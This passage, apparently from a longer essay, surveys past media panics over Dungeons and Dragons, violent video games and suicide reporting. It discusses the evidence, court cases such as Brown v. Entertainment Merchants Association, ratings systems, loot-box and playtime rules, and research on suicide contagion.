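On September 15, 1985, the CBS program *60 Minutes* gave the campaign its largest audience. Ed Bradley introduced Radecki as someone who had linked the game to 28 murders and suicides. "It is not coincidence", Radecki said, and called for a public inquiry by the product safety agency. Gary Gygax, the game's co-inventor, answered that nobody goes bankrupt from playing Monopoly and suggested that the critics were looking for any cause "other than their own failures as a parent", a cruel remark in a program that featured the Pullings. One case on the program was the death of two brothers named Erwin. Their parents had always said that the game played no part, and the broadcast enraged them, according to Gizmodo's *How We Won the War on Dungeons & Dragons*.

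Bonnie Bertram, who produced a later documentary on the scare, says in WNYC's *How Dungeons and Dragons Caused a Media Panic* that the murders and suicides "did have this one thing in common", but that correlation is not causation. Even the correlation was partly an illusion, because campaigners had collected the cases for their connection to the game. Choosing cases this way could make teenage deaths appear linked to anything common among teenagers, such as owning a bicycle.

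### How many deaths to expect

The pathologist James Zimring checked the campaigners' figures for a book about misleading fractions, as described by Kelly (2022), in *Dungeons & Dragons and Burgers*. In the early 1980s, about 12 in every 100,000 young Americans died by suicide each year. If the game had no effect, the expected number among three million players was therefore:

3,000,000 × 12 ÷ 100,000 = 360 deaths a year

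Zimring says the 28 cases came from about five years, in which one would expect some 1,800 suicides among players. The campaigners' whole list is less than 2% of that number, and it includes some murders. Even a harmless game with that many players would have produced a much longer list if anyone had been able to find all the cases, so the count does not support Radecki's argument that so many deaths could not be a coincidence.

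Zimring goes further, saying the game was "if anything, protective". The figures do not support this. The 28 cases were only those campaigners had heard about, largely from newspaper clippings, and nobody knows how many players died in total. Most suicides never appear in a newspaper, and a reporter who covers one may not learn what games the person played. Cardwell did a similar calculation (mistakenly giving a quarter of 128 as 64) and remarked that the statistics seemed to show the game preventing suicide, then added, "Of course it does neither." He was right to reject the protective effect, but the calculation cannot show that the game had no effect.

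If playing raised the risk of suicide by 5%, it would cause 18 more deaths a year, or 90 over five years, three times the number of cases on the list. That would be a serious harm, but neither collecting clippings nor doing Zimring's sum could have detected it. The figure of 360 is also rough, and may be too low, because players were probably mostly boys, who die by suicide more often than girls.

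To find an effect of that size, researchers would have had to compare many young people who had died with similar young people who had not, and count how many in each group had played. Radecki's proposed inquiry would have involved questioning police and parents about the deaths on the list, which might have explained some of those deaths but would have left out the millions of living players.

Psychologists mostly gave questionnaires to players instead. In *Personalities of Players of Dungeons and Dragons*, Carter and Lester (1998) found that 20 male players did not differ from ordinary undergraduates in depression, suicidal thoughts or three other traits. This counts against the idea that players were typically disturbed. But with only 20 men, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it provides little evidence about rare cases. Carter and Lester also mention earlier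 research in which players showed less empathy than other people.

Researchers have recently looked for benefits from the game. EN World's *Peer-Reviewed Study Says Dungeons & Dragons Good for Mental Health* describes an Australian experiment in which 25 people played for an hour a week over eight weeks, and their depression and anxiety declined. The experiment had no comparison group, so the improvement might have come from the weekly company or the passage of time. Walsh reports in *Roll for Insight* that some clinical psychologists now use the game in therapy.

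### Stackpole checks the clippings

*The Pulling Report* (Stackpole, 1990) is the most thorough examination of Pulling's evidence. Stackpole was a game designer with an obvious interest in defending the games, but he cited his sources, so readers could check them.

Stackpole began with the number of cases. In 1985 Pulling and Radecki had a list of 37 deaths and said that about five more were coming in every month. At that rate they should have added 120 by January 1987, but they had added two. Pulling later claimed 125 cases, but Stackpole could find only about 47 deaths, even counting the doubtful ones.

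He also found that she had altered newspaper articles. Doug Dollemore, a reporter in Arizona, had written a balanced story about a boy's death that ended with the mother saying she wanted answers. In the copy that Pulling distributed, the story ended with a police chief blaming role-playing games. Dollemore saw that the last column had been cut up and rearranged. Pulling also reprinted a *Washington Post* article about her own son without its final section, in which a classmate said that the boy had "a lot of problems anyway that weren't associated with the game".

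In 1988 Pulling estimated that 8% of people in the Richmond area were involved in Satanic worship. She told a reporter that she had reached this figure by adding 4% of teenagers to 4% of adults. When the reporter pointed out that this was still 4% of the population, Pulling replied that it did not matter because 8% was probably conservative.

Fredric Wertham had altered his evidence against comics in much the same way, but he worked from confidential clinical files, and nobody exposed him for 58 years. Pulling worked largely from newspapers, so Stackpole could catch her within a few years by finding the original articles.

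Stackpole also wrote to two convicted murderers whom Pulling used as examples. Sean Sellers replied that the game had contributed to his Satanism "like an interest in electronics can contribute to building a bomb". Sellers called it irrational or fanatical to present him as a typical player. Darren Molitor had written a letter against the game while awaiting trial, and BADD circulated it widely. He told Stackpole that he no longer thought the game was dangerous for everyone, although he still believed it had been dangerous for him. He had three of the rule books in prison. Convicted murderers have reasons to blame something else for their crimes, so neither account is strong evidence, but both men qualified the game's role more than Pulling did.

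### The courts, the schools and the publisher

Sheila Watters, a mother in Kentucky, sued TSR after her son Johnny Burnett died by suicide in 1987. She argued that the company had supplied the game to "mentally fragile persons" and had failed to warn that players might lose control of their minds. A federal trial judge ruled that the First Amendment barred the claim. In *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), the Sixth Circuit also ruled against her, but it relied on Kentucky negligence law and did not decide the constitutional question.

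Under that law, a company must take reasonable care to prevent injuries it can foresee. The judges reasoned that TSR could keep the game away from every fragile person only by not selling it at all. Johnny had played for years without causing his mother any problems, and if she could not foresee his death, the judges saw no reason to think that a company in Wisconsin could have foreseen it and given a warning. Her evidence that the game was dangerous was one sentence saying she had read about its "dangerous propensities" in publications including the *Paducah Sun*. The judges dismissed this as vague hearsay.

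The claim also failed on causation. Courts usually treat suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. Exceptions exist, such as when a jailer neglects a prisoner known to be suicidal, but none applied to TSR. A company that sells rule books learns almost nothing about its readers, which is one reason courts may answer the same legal questions differently in lawsuits over chatbot deaths.

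Schools could act without proving anything in court. Cardwell describes a junior high school where, in 1984, a teacher denounced four pupils as Satanists for playing Dungeons and Dragons before class. One of the four was a devout member of a fundamentalist church. Two of the parents, who worked in law enforcement, investigated and confirmed the pupils' account, and the teacher apologized. The school still didn't allow the game before class. But many schools and libraries used the game to encourage creativity, as the Sixth Circuit noted.

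TSR also censored itself. In the 1989 edition of *Advanced Dungeons & Dragons*, its main version of the game, it renamed devils "baatezu" and demons "tanar'ri", as Varney recounts in *Days of High Adventure*. The old names returned in the 2000 edition, under a new publisher. TSR also attached a slightly altered copy of the old Comics Code to its contracts with novelists, but James Lowder, an editor there, found that nobody enforced it. Colleagues told him that it was there so that, if anyone complained, TSR could say it followed the same rules as the publisher of *Archie*.

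The best-known official ban came much later, in a prison. In November 2004 an anonymous inmate at Waupun Correctional Institution in Wisconsin warned that Kevin Singer and three others were forming a Dungeons and Dragons gang. Officers took 21 books, 14 magazines and a 96-page manuscript from Singer's cell, and the prison banned the game. Singer sued under the First Amendment, and the Seventh Circuit ruled against him in *Singer v. Raemisch* (2010).

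Singer had statements from 15 people, including 11 inmates who had served more than 100 years between them and had never heard of gang activity connected with the game. The prison's one witness, its gang specialist, said that a Dungeon Master giving directions to players resembled a gang leader. Officials conceded that the game had never led to gang behavior, but they still won, because a prison rule that limits speech needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim such as security, and judges defer to prison staff on what is reasonable. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy wrote that "almost anything goes" under this kind of test, which is far easier to pass than strict or intermediate scrutiny. The case therefore offers very little guidance on what a state could do to a game or a chatbot outside prison.

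In justifying the ban, the judges also cited several earlier cases as "persuasive evidence" that such games could harm some people. They quoted a description in *Watters* of a boy who had lost touch with reality. That description was his mother's allegation, and her claim had failed 20 years earlier, in 1990, when the Sixth Circuit found no evidence of psychosis.

### Why so little law followed

The campaign usually failed when it had to prove that the game caused harm, as in its cases before the product safety agency and the Sixth Circuit. It did better with people who could restrict the game on their own authority, such as principals, prison officers and TSR's managers. But the comics campaigners also lacked proof and still got a powerful industry code, so weak evidence cannot fully explain why the game was barely regulated.

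Political connections made a difference. In 1985, the year of BADD's petition, the Parents Music Resource Center was campaigning for warnings on records with sexual or violent lyrics. Its founders, who included Tipper Gore and other wives of prominent members of Congress, obtained a Senate hearing. Record companies then began putting advisory stickers on albums, although no law required them. Wilson (2019), in *Demons & Devils*, contrasts this with BADD's "meager successes" and notes that the music campaign was almost entirely secular. Both groups wanted warnings, but BADD had no senators to pressure the publisher and had to ask a federal agency for a formal rule.

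BADD's religious language probably also hurt it. Cardwell traces the main accusation from casting hexes to suicide, then murder, and, around 1990, Satan worship. Fear of the occult could persuade a church or a school board, but it gave Congress little basis for legislation, since the First Amendment also stops the government from taking sides on religion.

The game was also hard to regulate. Comics publishers had needed wholesalers for every new issue, but a group could play Dungeons and Dragons for years with a few books. The players made up most of what happened, so removing the word "demon" from the rules would not have stopped them from using it. Bad publicity did not obviously hurt sales. Cardwell reports that TSR's sales quadrupled in the year of Egbert's disappearance, after doubling in earlier years, though a new distribution deal with Random House may account for some of the growth.

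The campaign's leaders eventually lost their standing. The University of Illinois withdrew Radecki's honorary clinical title in 1985, but he kept claiming for years to be on its faculty. In 1992 the state revoked his medical license over allegations of sexual misconduct with a patient. BADD ended when Pulling died in 1997.

The accusation came back briefly in 1999, when early *Washington Post* stories linked role-playing games to the Columbine High School shootings. This time the game's new publisher, Wizards of the Coast, responded at once. Stackpole advised it to challenge the *Post* to name its sources, and a publicist, Jenny Bendel, asked reporters who had played the game whether they believed the story. Varney writes that the *Post* removed the references within three days.

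## Video games: a rating system that survived and sales bans that did not

After the Columbine shootings, the story about video games lasted for years, while the one about role-playing games lasted only days. This was partly because the two killers really had played the shooting games Doom and Quake. Americans had already been arguing about violent games since 1976.

### From Death Race to Columbine

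In July 1976 an Associated Press reporter, Wendy Walker, wrote about Death Race, an arcade game she had seen children playing in a shopping mall. Players drove a car at stick figures, and each one they hit turned into a cross-shaped tombstone. The manufacturer, Exidy, called the figures gremlins, but it had taken the game's name from a film about running over pedestrians. The Video Game History Foundation's *A Video Game By Any Other Name* reports that Walker compared the sound of a collision to "the scream of a child".

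The *New York Times* and *60 Minutes* covered the controversy over Death Race. Gerald Driessen, a psychologist at the National Safety Council, told the *Times* that most players would not drive at pedestrians, but he asked whether one in a thousand or one in a million might. Nobody had the data to answer him. Kocurek notes in *The Agony and the Exidy* that arcades already had many games about gunfights and bombing raids, which caused no such outrage. She suggests that people accepted violence by soldiers and cowboys more easily than lawless violence. Exidy had planned a short run of Death Race, but an executive later said that the publicity helped it build more than ten times as many machines.

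On November 9, 1982, Surgeon General C. Everett Koop gave a lecture in Pittsburgh on family violence. When someone asked whether video games led to violence, he said they did. He withdrew the remark the next day, saying it was "not based on any accumulated scientific evidence", according to Multinational Monitor's *Video Games Under Fire* (1982). In his later notes on the lecture, *Family Violence*, Koop recalled that two lawsuits from the industry had reached his department by the next morning, and that he hid at the wrong airport gate to avoid reporters. He had made many of the same comments two weeks earlier to pediatricians, who reacted calmly. The National Library of Medicine says he went on to encourage research on the question.

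Better graphics brought the issue to Congress. In Mortal Kombat, a player could kill an opponent by tearing out his heart. In Night Trap, which used filmed actors, the player tried to protect young women from attackers who drained their blood. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl proposed a federal panel to create a warning system for games and held a hearing on December 9, 1993. That morning, a coalition of more than 100 companies announced it would develop its own ratings (Los Angeles Times, *Video Game Executives Aren't Kidding Around With Ratings System*, 1993). Lieberman warned that ratings must not become "a fig leaf for the industry to hide behind".

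The two largest console companies then attacked each other in front of the senators. Sega said it sold its violent games mainly to adults, and Nintendo said this was untrue. When Lieberman criticized a toy pistol sold with one Sega game, Sega's witness held up a Nintendo accessory that looked like a bazooka. Only three senators attended (Walsh, 1993, *Coalition To Develop Rating System for Video Games*), but they had a bill ready. "If you don't do something about it, we will," Kohl said. The senators who investigated comics had made much the same threat in 1955.

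Coverage was much heavier after Columbine in April 1999, and it framed the games as having trained or numbed the killers, who murdered 13 people. Salon (1999) quoted a CNN report that the boys spent hours "trying to kill each other with digital guns and explosive devices". That accurately described a hobby they shared with millions of others. The Los Angeles Times' *Real Mayhem Renews Cry Against Video Game Kind* illustrated this with a profile of a 20-year-old player who disliked shooting real animals and usually missed.

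When the US Secret Service and the Department of Education later studied 41 school attackers, they identified only five with an interest in violent video games. Their records may have missed some players, but one would expect a higher number if the games were a common cause. The sociologist Karen Sternheimer notes in USC's *Killer Video Games Do Not Produce Killer Kids* that youth violence also fell sharply in the decade after Doom came out in 1993, while game sales soared. This decline is stronger evidence against a large effect on crime than against a small one, since many other things changed in those years.

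People are quicker to blame a product when they are reluctant to blame the person. Reporters blamed games more readily when a young killer was white and middle-class. Sternheimer analyzed newspaper coverage and concluded that such killers "retain their status as children easily influenced by a game", while reporters treated Black boys as simply dangerous (quoted in USC Dornsife's *Why Do the Young Become Homicidal?*). *The Man with the Gun Is a Boy Who Plays Games* (2023) cites later research in which psychologists found the same pattern in news reports and in an experiment.

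### How the ratings work

In 1994 the console companies and other publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Lieberman and Kohl held another hearing that July, praised the plan and agreed to drop their bill once the ratings were in use, according to Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes*. Wal-Mart promised to promote the ratings. A group of computer software companies wanted its own system, but that system eventually lost to the ESRB's.

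The publisher of a boxed game sends the board a questionnaire and a video that includes the game's most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a category. The main categories today are E (Everyone), E10+ (10 and older), T (Teen), M (Mature, 17 and older) and AO (Adults Only). A short description, such as "Blood and Gore", explains the rating. For most games sold only as downloads, the publisher fills in an online form and software assigns the rating.

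No federal law requires games to be rated, but console makers won't allow an unrated game on their machines, and most large shops won't stock one. The ratings board can fine a publisher that hides content. In 2005, players found a disabled sex scene in the files of Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, and the board changed the game's rating from M (Mature) to AO (Adults Only). Major chains stopped selling the game until the publisher produced a version without the scene.

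Senator Hillary Clinton responded to the same scandal with a bill to make retailers enforce the ratings. Those who sold M-rated games to minors would have faced fines and community service, according to *Teaching Us to Fear* (2022). Congress did not pass the bill.

The ESRB restricted publishers less than the Comics Code had. A horror comic could not get the Code's seal, but a horror game can get an M rating and still sell very well. Kocurek notes that only 5% of the games rated in 2010 received an M, but five of that year's ten best sellers had one. An AO rating is closer to a ban, because the console makers refuse such games and most retail chains won't carry them. Publishers therefore had little reason to leave the system as long as they could avoid an AO rating.

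### What the undercover shoppers found

Six weeks after the Columbine shooting, President Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study the marketing of violent entertainment to children. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013) traces the agency's undercover surveys to that request. In these surveys, the FTC sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to try to buy M-rated games.

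In 2000, shops sold M-rated games to young undercover shoppers 84% of the time, according to *FTC Survey* from the Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' own trade group. It adds, "Clearly, we were not doing a very good job." Techdirt's *If Your Kid's Playing M-Rated Games, You Can't Blame The Retailer* (2013) puts the figure at 85%. The rate fell to 69% in 2003 and 42% in the next survey, when the FTC found that national chains sold the games 35% of the time and local shops 63%. By 2009 the overall rate was 20%. The FTC (2009) told Congress that GameStop and Target were refusing about nine in ten young shoppers, while Toys "R" Us still sold to 44%. Most of the big retailers belonged to an ESRB council that sent in its own undercover shoppers twice a year.

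In a 2013 FTC survey, only 13% of the teenagers sent to buy an M-rated game succeeded, compared with 24% of those sent to buy a ticket to an R-rated film. The game industry's code had become hard for teenagers to get around in stores, even though no law backed it. But the survey did not measure how many children played M-rated games bought by a parent or older sibling, and, as Digital Trends pointed out, it left out online stores.

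### *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*

In 2005, when the most recent FTC figure was still 69%, California's legislature chose not to rely on shops and banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. A game also had to meet three conditions that legislators adapted from obscenity law: a reasonable person would find that it appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", it was patently offensive by community standards of what suits minors, and it lacked serious value for them. Parents could still buy the games for their children.

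The industry sued before California's law took effect, and lower courts blocked it. Federal judges also rejected similar laws from Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Louisiana, St. Louis County and Indianapolis. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two against California, but only five justices joined the majority opinion.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for those five, said the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do. The few old exceptions include obscenity, which covers only sexual material. A legislature cannot create a new exception because it thinks the harm of some kind of speech outweighs its value. California would have had a better case if Americans had a long tradition of keeping violent stories from children, but Scalia found none. He cited the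 violence in children's stories such as "Snow White", in which the wicked queen dances to death in red-hot slippers.

Scalia then listed earlier alarms about media. Critics blamed dime novels for juvenile crime in the 1800s. In 1909 the *New York Times* reported that police now considered films worse than dime novels. Radio dramas came next, followed by comic books, television and music lyrics. In a footnote, he recounted Fredric Wertham's testimony against comics and Governor Dewey's veto of New York's comics bill. Scalia called California's law "the latest episode in a long series of failed attempts".

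Scalia used this history to show that there was no legal tradition of restriction. People's mistakes about dime novels do not show that they are wrong about games, and he did not say that they did. He wrote that efforts to get Congress to restrict comics had failed, but his account left out the industry code that drove out horror comics anyway and the sales ban that Connecticut passed in 1955.

Because the law restricted speech based on its content, it had to pass strict scrutiny. California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could predict one from conflicting studies. Scalia replied that this was allowed only under intermediate scrutiny, and that here the state "bears the risk of uncertainty".

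Scalia was scathing about the studies, most of them by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that the effects were about the same size as those of television violence, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even from a picture of a gun. California had not restricted any of those, so Scalia doubted that the state was pursuing its stated aim. He also quoted a lower court's view that nearly all the research was "based on correlation, not evidence of causation". This was unfair to the experiments, which did test causation. Their weakness was that they measured responses such as word completion, which are very different from hurting someone.

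The law was a poor fit in other ways. It let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child a game that the state considered dangerous, and it also restricted children whose parents did not mind. The ESRB already gave worried parents most of the help they needed. Although 20% of young shoppers could still buy M-rated games, Scalia did not think this justified a law. He noted that about 18% of retailers illegally sold alcohol to minors.

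Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed only that the law was too vague. He wrote that Americans have no shared standard for how much violence suits a child, and that the law did not distinguish small children from 17-year-olds. But he thought the majority too quickly treated a new technology as a version of something familiar. Scalia had argued that interactivity was nothing new, because readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since 1969. Alito compared reading about the ax murder in *Crime and Punishment* with playing the murderer in a game, where the player would choose to kill, swing an imaginary ax and hear the victim cry out. He suspected that playing could affect some minors differently, especially troubled teenagers. He had no data to prove this, but his objection matters for chatbots because they respond to the user far more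 flexibly than any game he described.

In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer would have upheld the law even under strict scrutiny. He considered the burden on speech modest, since the law only made a child ask a parent. He argued that games teach effectively, which is why the army trains soldiers with them. He cited experiments, studies that followed children over time, and statements by medical and psychological associations, and listed the research on both sides in two long appendices. He also found it odd that a state could forbid a shop to sell a 13-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but could forbid the sale of a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills a woman only if she is also topless. The other dissenter, Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that the First Amendment had never included a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

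Breyer admitted he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right and would have deferred to the legislature. Scalia thought the uncertainty was enough to defeat the law. Under his approach, a state that acts while the evidence is disputed will usually lose, although rulings since 2025 on age checks have given states more leeway to regulate in some cases.

Alito and Breyer both feared that shops would stop enforcing the ratings once the threat of a law was gone. That had not happened by 2013, when the FTC found fewer sales to minors than before the decision. Parents' expectations and the chains' concern for their reputations may have been enough to keep them enforcing the ratings.

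### Do violent games make players aggressive?

Many researchers who believe violent video games make players more aggressive rely on Anderson's General Aggression Model. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression* explains that, under this model, violent media affect a person's thoughts, emotions and arousal, which in turn shape behavior both immediately and over the long term.

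Laboratory experiments test the short-term part. Researchers commonly assign students at random to play a violent or a nonviolent game for perhaps 20 minutes. Each student then competes with an unseen opponent to press a button first, and chooses how loud and long a blast of noise the loser will hear. A louder or longer blast counts as more aggression. Anderson and colleagues (2010) combined such experiments and found a correlation of about 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalyzed the data and found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. After they corrected for this, the effect on aggressive behavior was very small. Researchers have also scored the noise test in many ways, which makes it easier to find an effect by chance.

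Studies that follow young people for months or years are more relevant to parents. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 of them, with more than 17,000 participants aged 9 to 19. Those who played violent games more were somewhat more physically aggressive later, even after accounting for their initial aggression. The standardized effect was about 0.08. If aggression were scored like IQ, with an average of 100, a teenager who played violent games more than about five in six others would later score roughly one point higher than an average player who started out equally aggressive.

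Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 such studies and found an effect of about 0.06, almost the same as Prescott and colleagues found. Prescott and colleagues treat the effect as real and worth worrying about. Drummond and colleagues argue that an effect this small could come from flaws in questionnaires, and note that better studies tended to find smaller effects.

Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) tried to remove some of those flaws. They published their hypotheses and method before analyzing the data, to guard against choosing an analysis for its result. They asked roughly 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds what games they played, used official ratings to judge how violent the games were, and asked a parent or carer about each teenager's aggressive behavior. They found no link between playing violent games and aggression. This is probably the most careful single study on the skeptical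 side, but it covers only one point in time, and parents do not see everything.

The American Psychological Association has changed its emphasis. In 2005 it said that violent games increase aggressive behavior, a statement Breyer quoted in his dissent. A later task force found a link with aggression but insufficient evidence of a link with crime or delinquency, according to *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*. In 2020 the association confirmed a small, reliable link with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but warned that there was not enough evidence to blame games for violence. Some politicians still blame them. GamesBeat's *RFK Jr. and the facts about video games causing gun deaths* describes Robert F. Kennedy Jr. connecting games with gun deaths, as President Trump had in his first term.

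Recent work has not settled whether violent games desensitize players. *Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 review article, calls the evidence mixed. It cites a brain-imaging study in which young men who had played a violent game responded to violence with no less emotion or empathy than those who had played a nonviolent one.

A 2026 dispute shows how technical the argument has become. Lacko and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same Czech teenagers repeatedly and reported that they did not become more aggressive after playing more violent games than usual. Teng and Bushman reanalyzed the data and objected that the team had counted only the most violent of up to three games each teenager named. They also questioned the empathy measure, because teenagers who scored higher on it also scored higher on aggression. The original team replied in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video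 Game Research* that it had not asked how long teenagers spent on each game, so other scoring methods would have confused violent content with the total amount of play. It reran its models and found no problem with the empathy measure.

Violent games probably have at most a very small effect on everyday aggression, and nobody has shown that they cause serious violence. As with Dungeons and Dragons, an effect on a few unusual people is still possible.

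### Compulsive play and spending

Two other harms did gain official recognition, and critics had raised both very early. In 1982 the Consumer Association of Penang asked Malaysia's government to ban arcade games. Its memorandum described children who could not stop playing, and some who went hungry to save money for the machines. It also complained that traditional games were dying out. The government agreed, and Malaysia became the fourth country in Southeast Asia to outlaw the games that year.

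In 2019 the World Health Organization's member states adopted a new international list of diseases that included gaming disorder. A person with the disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite the harm. Playing for many hours is not enough for a diagnosis; the problem must seriously damage family life, school, work or another important area of life, normally for at least a year. Stevens and colleagues (2021) combined 53 studies and estimated that about 3% of people had the disorder, or about 2% when they counted only studies with better samples.

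Aarseth and colleagues (2017) opposed the diagnosis, arguing that the evidence was weak and that a formal label would feed a moral panic and stigmatize healthy players. They also noted that many people who play compulsively have depression or anxiety and may be gaming to cope. It is similarly hard to tell whether heavy AI use causes loneliness or results from it. But a teenager who has stopped going to school because of a game may need help whichever problem came first.

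The spending problem grew as companies began giving games away and charging for items inside them. A loot box is a package that players buy without knowing its contents, like a pack of trading cards. Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed more than 7,000 players and found that those with more symptoms of problem gambling spent more on loot boxes. The boxes may lead people into gambling or attract people who already gamble, but either way companies earn a good deal from people who have trouble stopping.

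Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal in 2018. But Xiao (2023) still found them in 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there, so the ban had little practical effect. In the United States, the ESRB added a label in 2020 for games that sell random items. In January 2025 the maker of Genshin Impact agreed to pay the FTC $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent.

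The FTC's largest case concerned ordinary purchases. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million, including $245 million for refunds. The FTC said Fortnite's confusing buttons led players to buy things by accident, children could run up charges without a parent's approval, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their banks. The other $275 million was a penalty for collecting personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The FTC also objected that Epic had left voice and text chat on by default, which put children in contact with strangers. Epic agreed to turn chat off by default for children and teenagers.

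The FTC used existing laws on unfair business practices and children's privacy against Epic, so it did not need to show that shooting games like Fortnite are harmful. Its evidence was about buttons, charges and default settings, which are much easier to document than a change in a child's character. Epic settled, so no judge decided whether any of the new requirements raised a First Amendment problem.

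### Limits on playing time

South Korea and China went further and restricted when children could play. From November 2011, South Korean companies had to block players under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. The country's Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 2014. The rule was meant to help children sleep more, but Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) estimated that teenagers slept only about a minute and a half longer. Some teenagers used a parent's identity number to log in, and the rule did not cover phone games, which soon became more popular than computer games.

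South Korea's rule that games must shut children out at night ended after Microsoft changed the account system for Minecraft, a building game popular with children. The company required South Korean players to be adults rather than build a separate system to enforce the rule. Players protested, the government announced in August 2021 that it would drop the rule, and it lapsed at the start of 2022. Parents can still ask a company to block their child at hours they choose.

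China, by contrast, tightened its restrictions. In 2019 it limited players under 18 to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing at night. Since September 2021 companies may let them play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, which adds up to three hours in an ordinary week. Players have to register under their real names, and companies check the names against a state system. Some companies, including Tencent, also use facial recognition to catch children using adult accounts.

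Chinese industry figures suggested in 2022 that more than three quarters of minors were playing for three hours a week or less. In an independent study, Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined about seven billion hours of play in China from before and after the 2019 limits and found no sign that heavy play had become less common. Their data did not identify players' ages and ended before the stricter 2021 limits began, so those limits may have worked better. It is hard to tell from company records, because a child who plays on a grandparent's account is recorded as an adult.

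## Reporting of suicides: a media alarm that was borne out

Critics of comics, Dungeons and Dragons and video games all feared that young people would copy what they read or played. Researchers have found much better evidence of copying after the media report a celebrity's suicide, when more people die by suicide. For a long time, the claim that these reports led to copying had no more support than the charges against comics.

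The fear goes back to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself over a failed love. Rumors spread that readers across Europe were doing the same, and authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book. Nobody has produced solid evidence of a wave of deaths, and the sociologist Frank Furedi has called the affair "the media's first moral panic".

In 1897 another sociologist, Émile Durkheim, concluded that imitation might affect a few people close to the person who died, but not a whole country's suicide rate. Most researchers accepted this for decades. In 1967 Jerome Motto checked it by looking at suicides in seven cities where strikes had shut down the newspapers. If reports led to deaths, suicides should have fallen during the strikes, but he found no fall.

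### Phillips and the front page

The first strong evidence came from the sociologist David Phillips, who studied suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967 (*The influence of suggestion on suicide*, 1974). For each one, he compared the number of US suicides in the month the story ran with the average for the same month a year earlier and a year later. If the story ran late in the month, he used the following month instead.

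One story concerned Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader who died after the press revealed that he was Jewish. It appeared at the start of November 1965:

Expected suicides: (1,639 + 1,665) ÷ 2 = 1,652

Actual suicides: 1,710

This method removes seasonal effects and any steady trend. A gap of 58 deaths in one month could easily be chance, but deaths rose after 26 of the 33 stories. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a thousand tries.

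Phillips then tested whether the stories caused the extra suicides. Suicides were not unusually high in the month before a story. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the extra deaths came in that month, but when it ran in the second half, most came in the next. The rise was also larger for stories that spent more days on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, then the country's best-selling paper. British suicides rose by about 14% after the two stories that London's *Daily Mirror* also put on its front page, and fell slightly after the others, though two stories is a very small sample.

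He also considered whether readers were reacting to grief. In that case suicides should have risen sharply after the deaths of presidents, but they rose after five such deaths and fell after three. He also considered whether some social change had caused both the famous suicide and the others, in which case the rise should have started before the story appeared.

Later work on a longer run of front-page stories, from 1947 to 1977, found that the national suicide rate rose reliably only after stories about celebrities. This weakens one of Phillips's arguments against grief as the explanation, which was that most of the people in his stories had been little known. But in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), he and Lundie Carstensen found a similar pattern among teenagers. In total, 1,666 American teenagers died by suicide in the week after one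 of 38 television stories, about 7% more than expected. The rise was greater when more networks carried the story.

Phillips was less successful with fiction. He reported that soap opera suicides in 1977 had led to real deaths, but he had taken the broadcast dates from newspaper summaries. Kessler and a coauthor (1984) found that eight of the 13 dates were wrong, and that the effect disappeared when they used the right ones.

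### The Vienna underground

A better test is to change the reporting and see whether deaths fall, and Vienna came close to running one. Suicides and attempts on the city's underground railway rose from 1984, while newspapers often covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for reporters and urged newspapers to print less about these deaths, or nothing.

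Coverage changed markedly. There were 19 suicides and attempts on the underground in the first half of 1987 and three in the second. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, 1998) followed the figures to 1996 and found that they stayed low.

The numbers are small, and the association acted at a peak, when a fall was likely anyway. Nine years of low figures are unlikely to be chance, but some other cause of the rise may have passed. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a 2024 review, reports that an earlier analysis found no significant link between clusters of deaths and newspaper reports, and it treats the causal question as open. Nobody has repeated the experiment, and *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no other study of reporting guidance for a single site.

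The best evidence against these doubts comes from the rest of Austria. The association later distributed its guidelines nationwide, and suicides fell most clearly in regions where newspapers cooperated closely, according to Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*. A chance peak in suicides on one city's underground would not explain this regional pattern.

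### What the combined studies found

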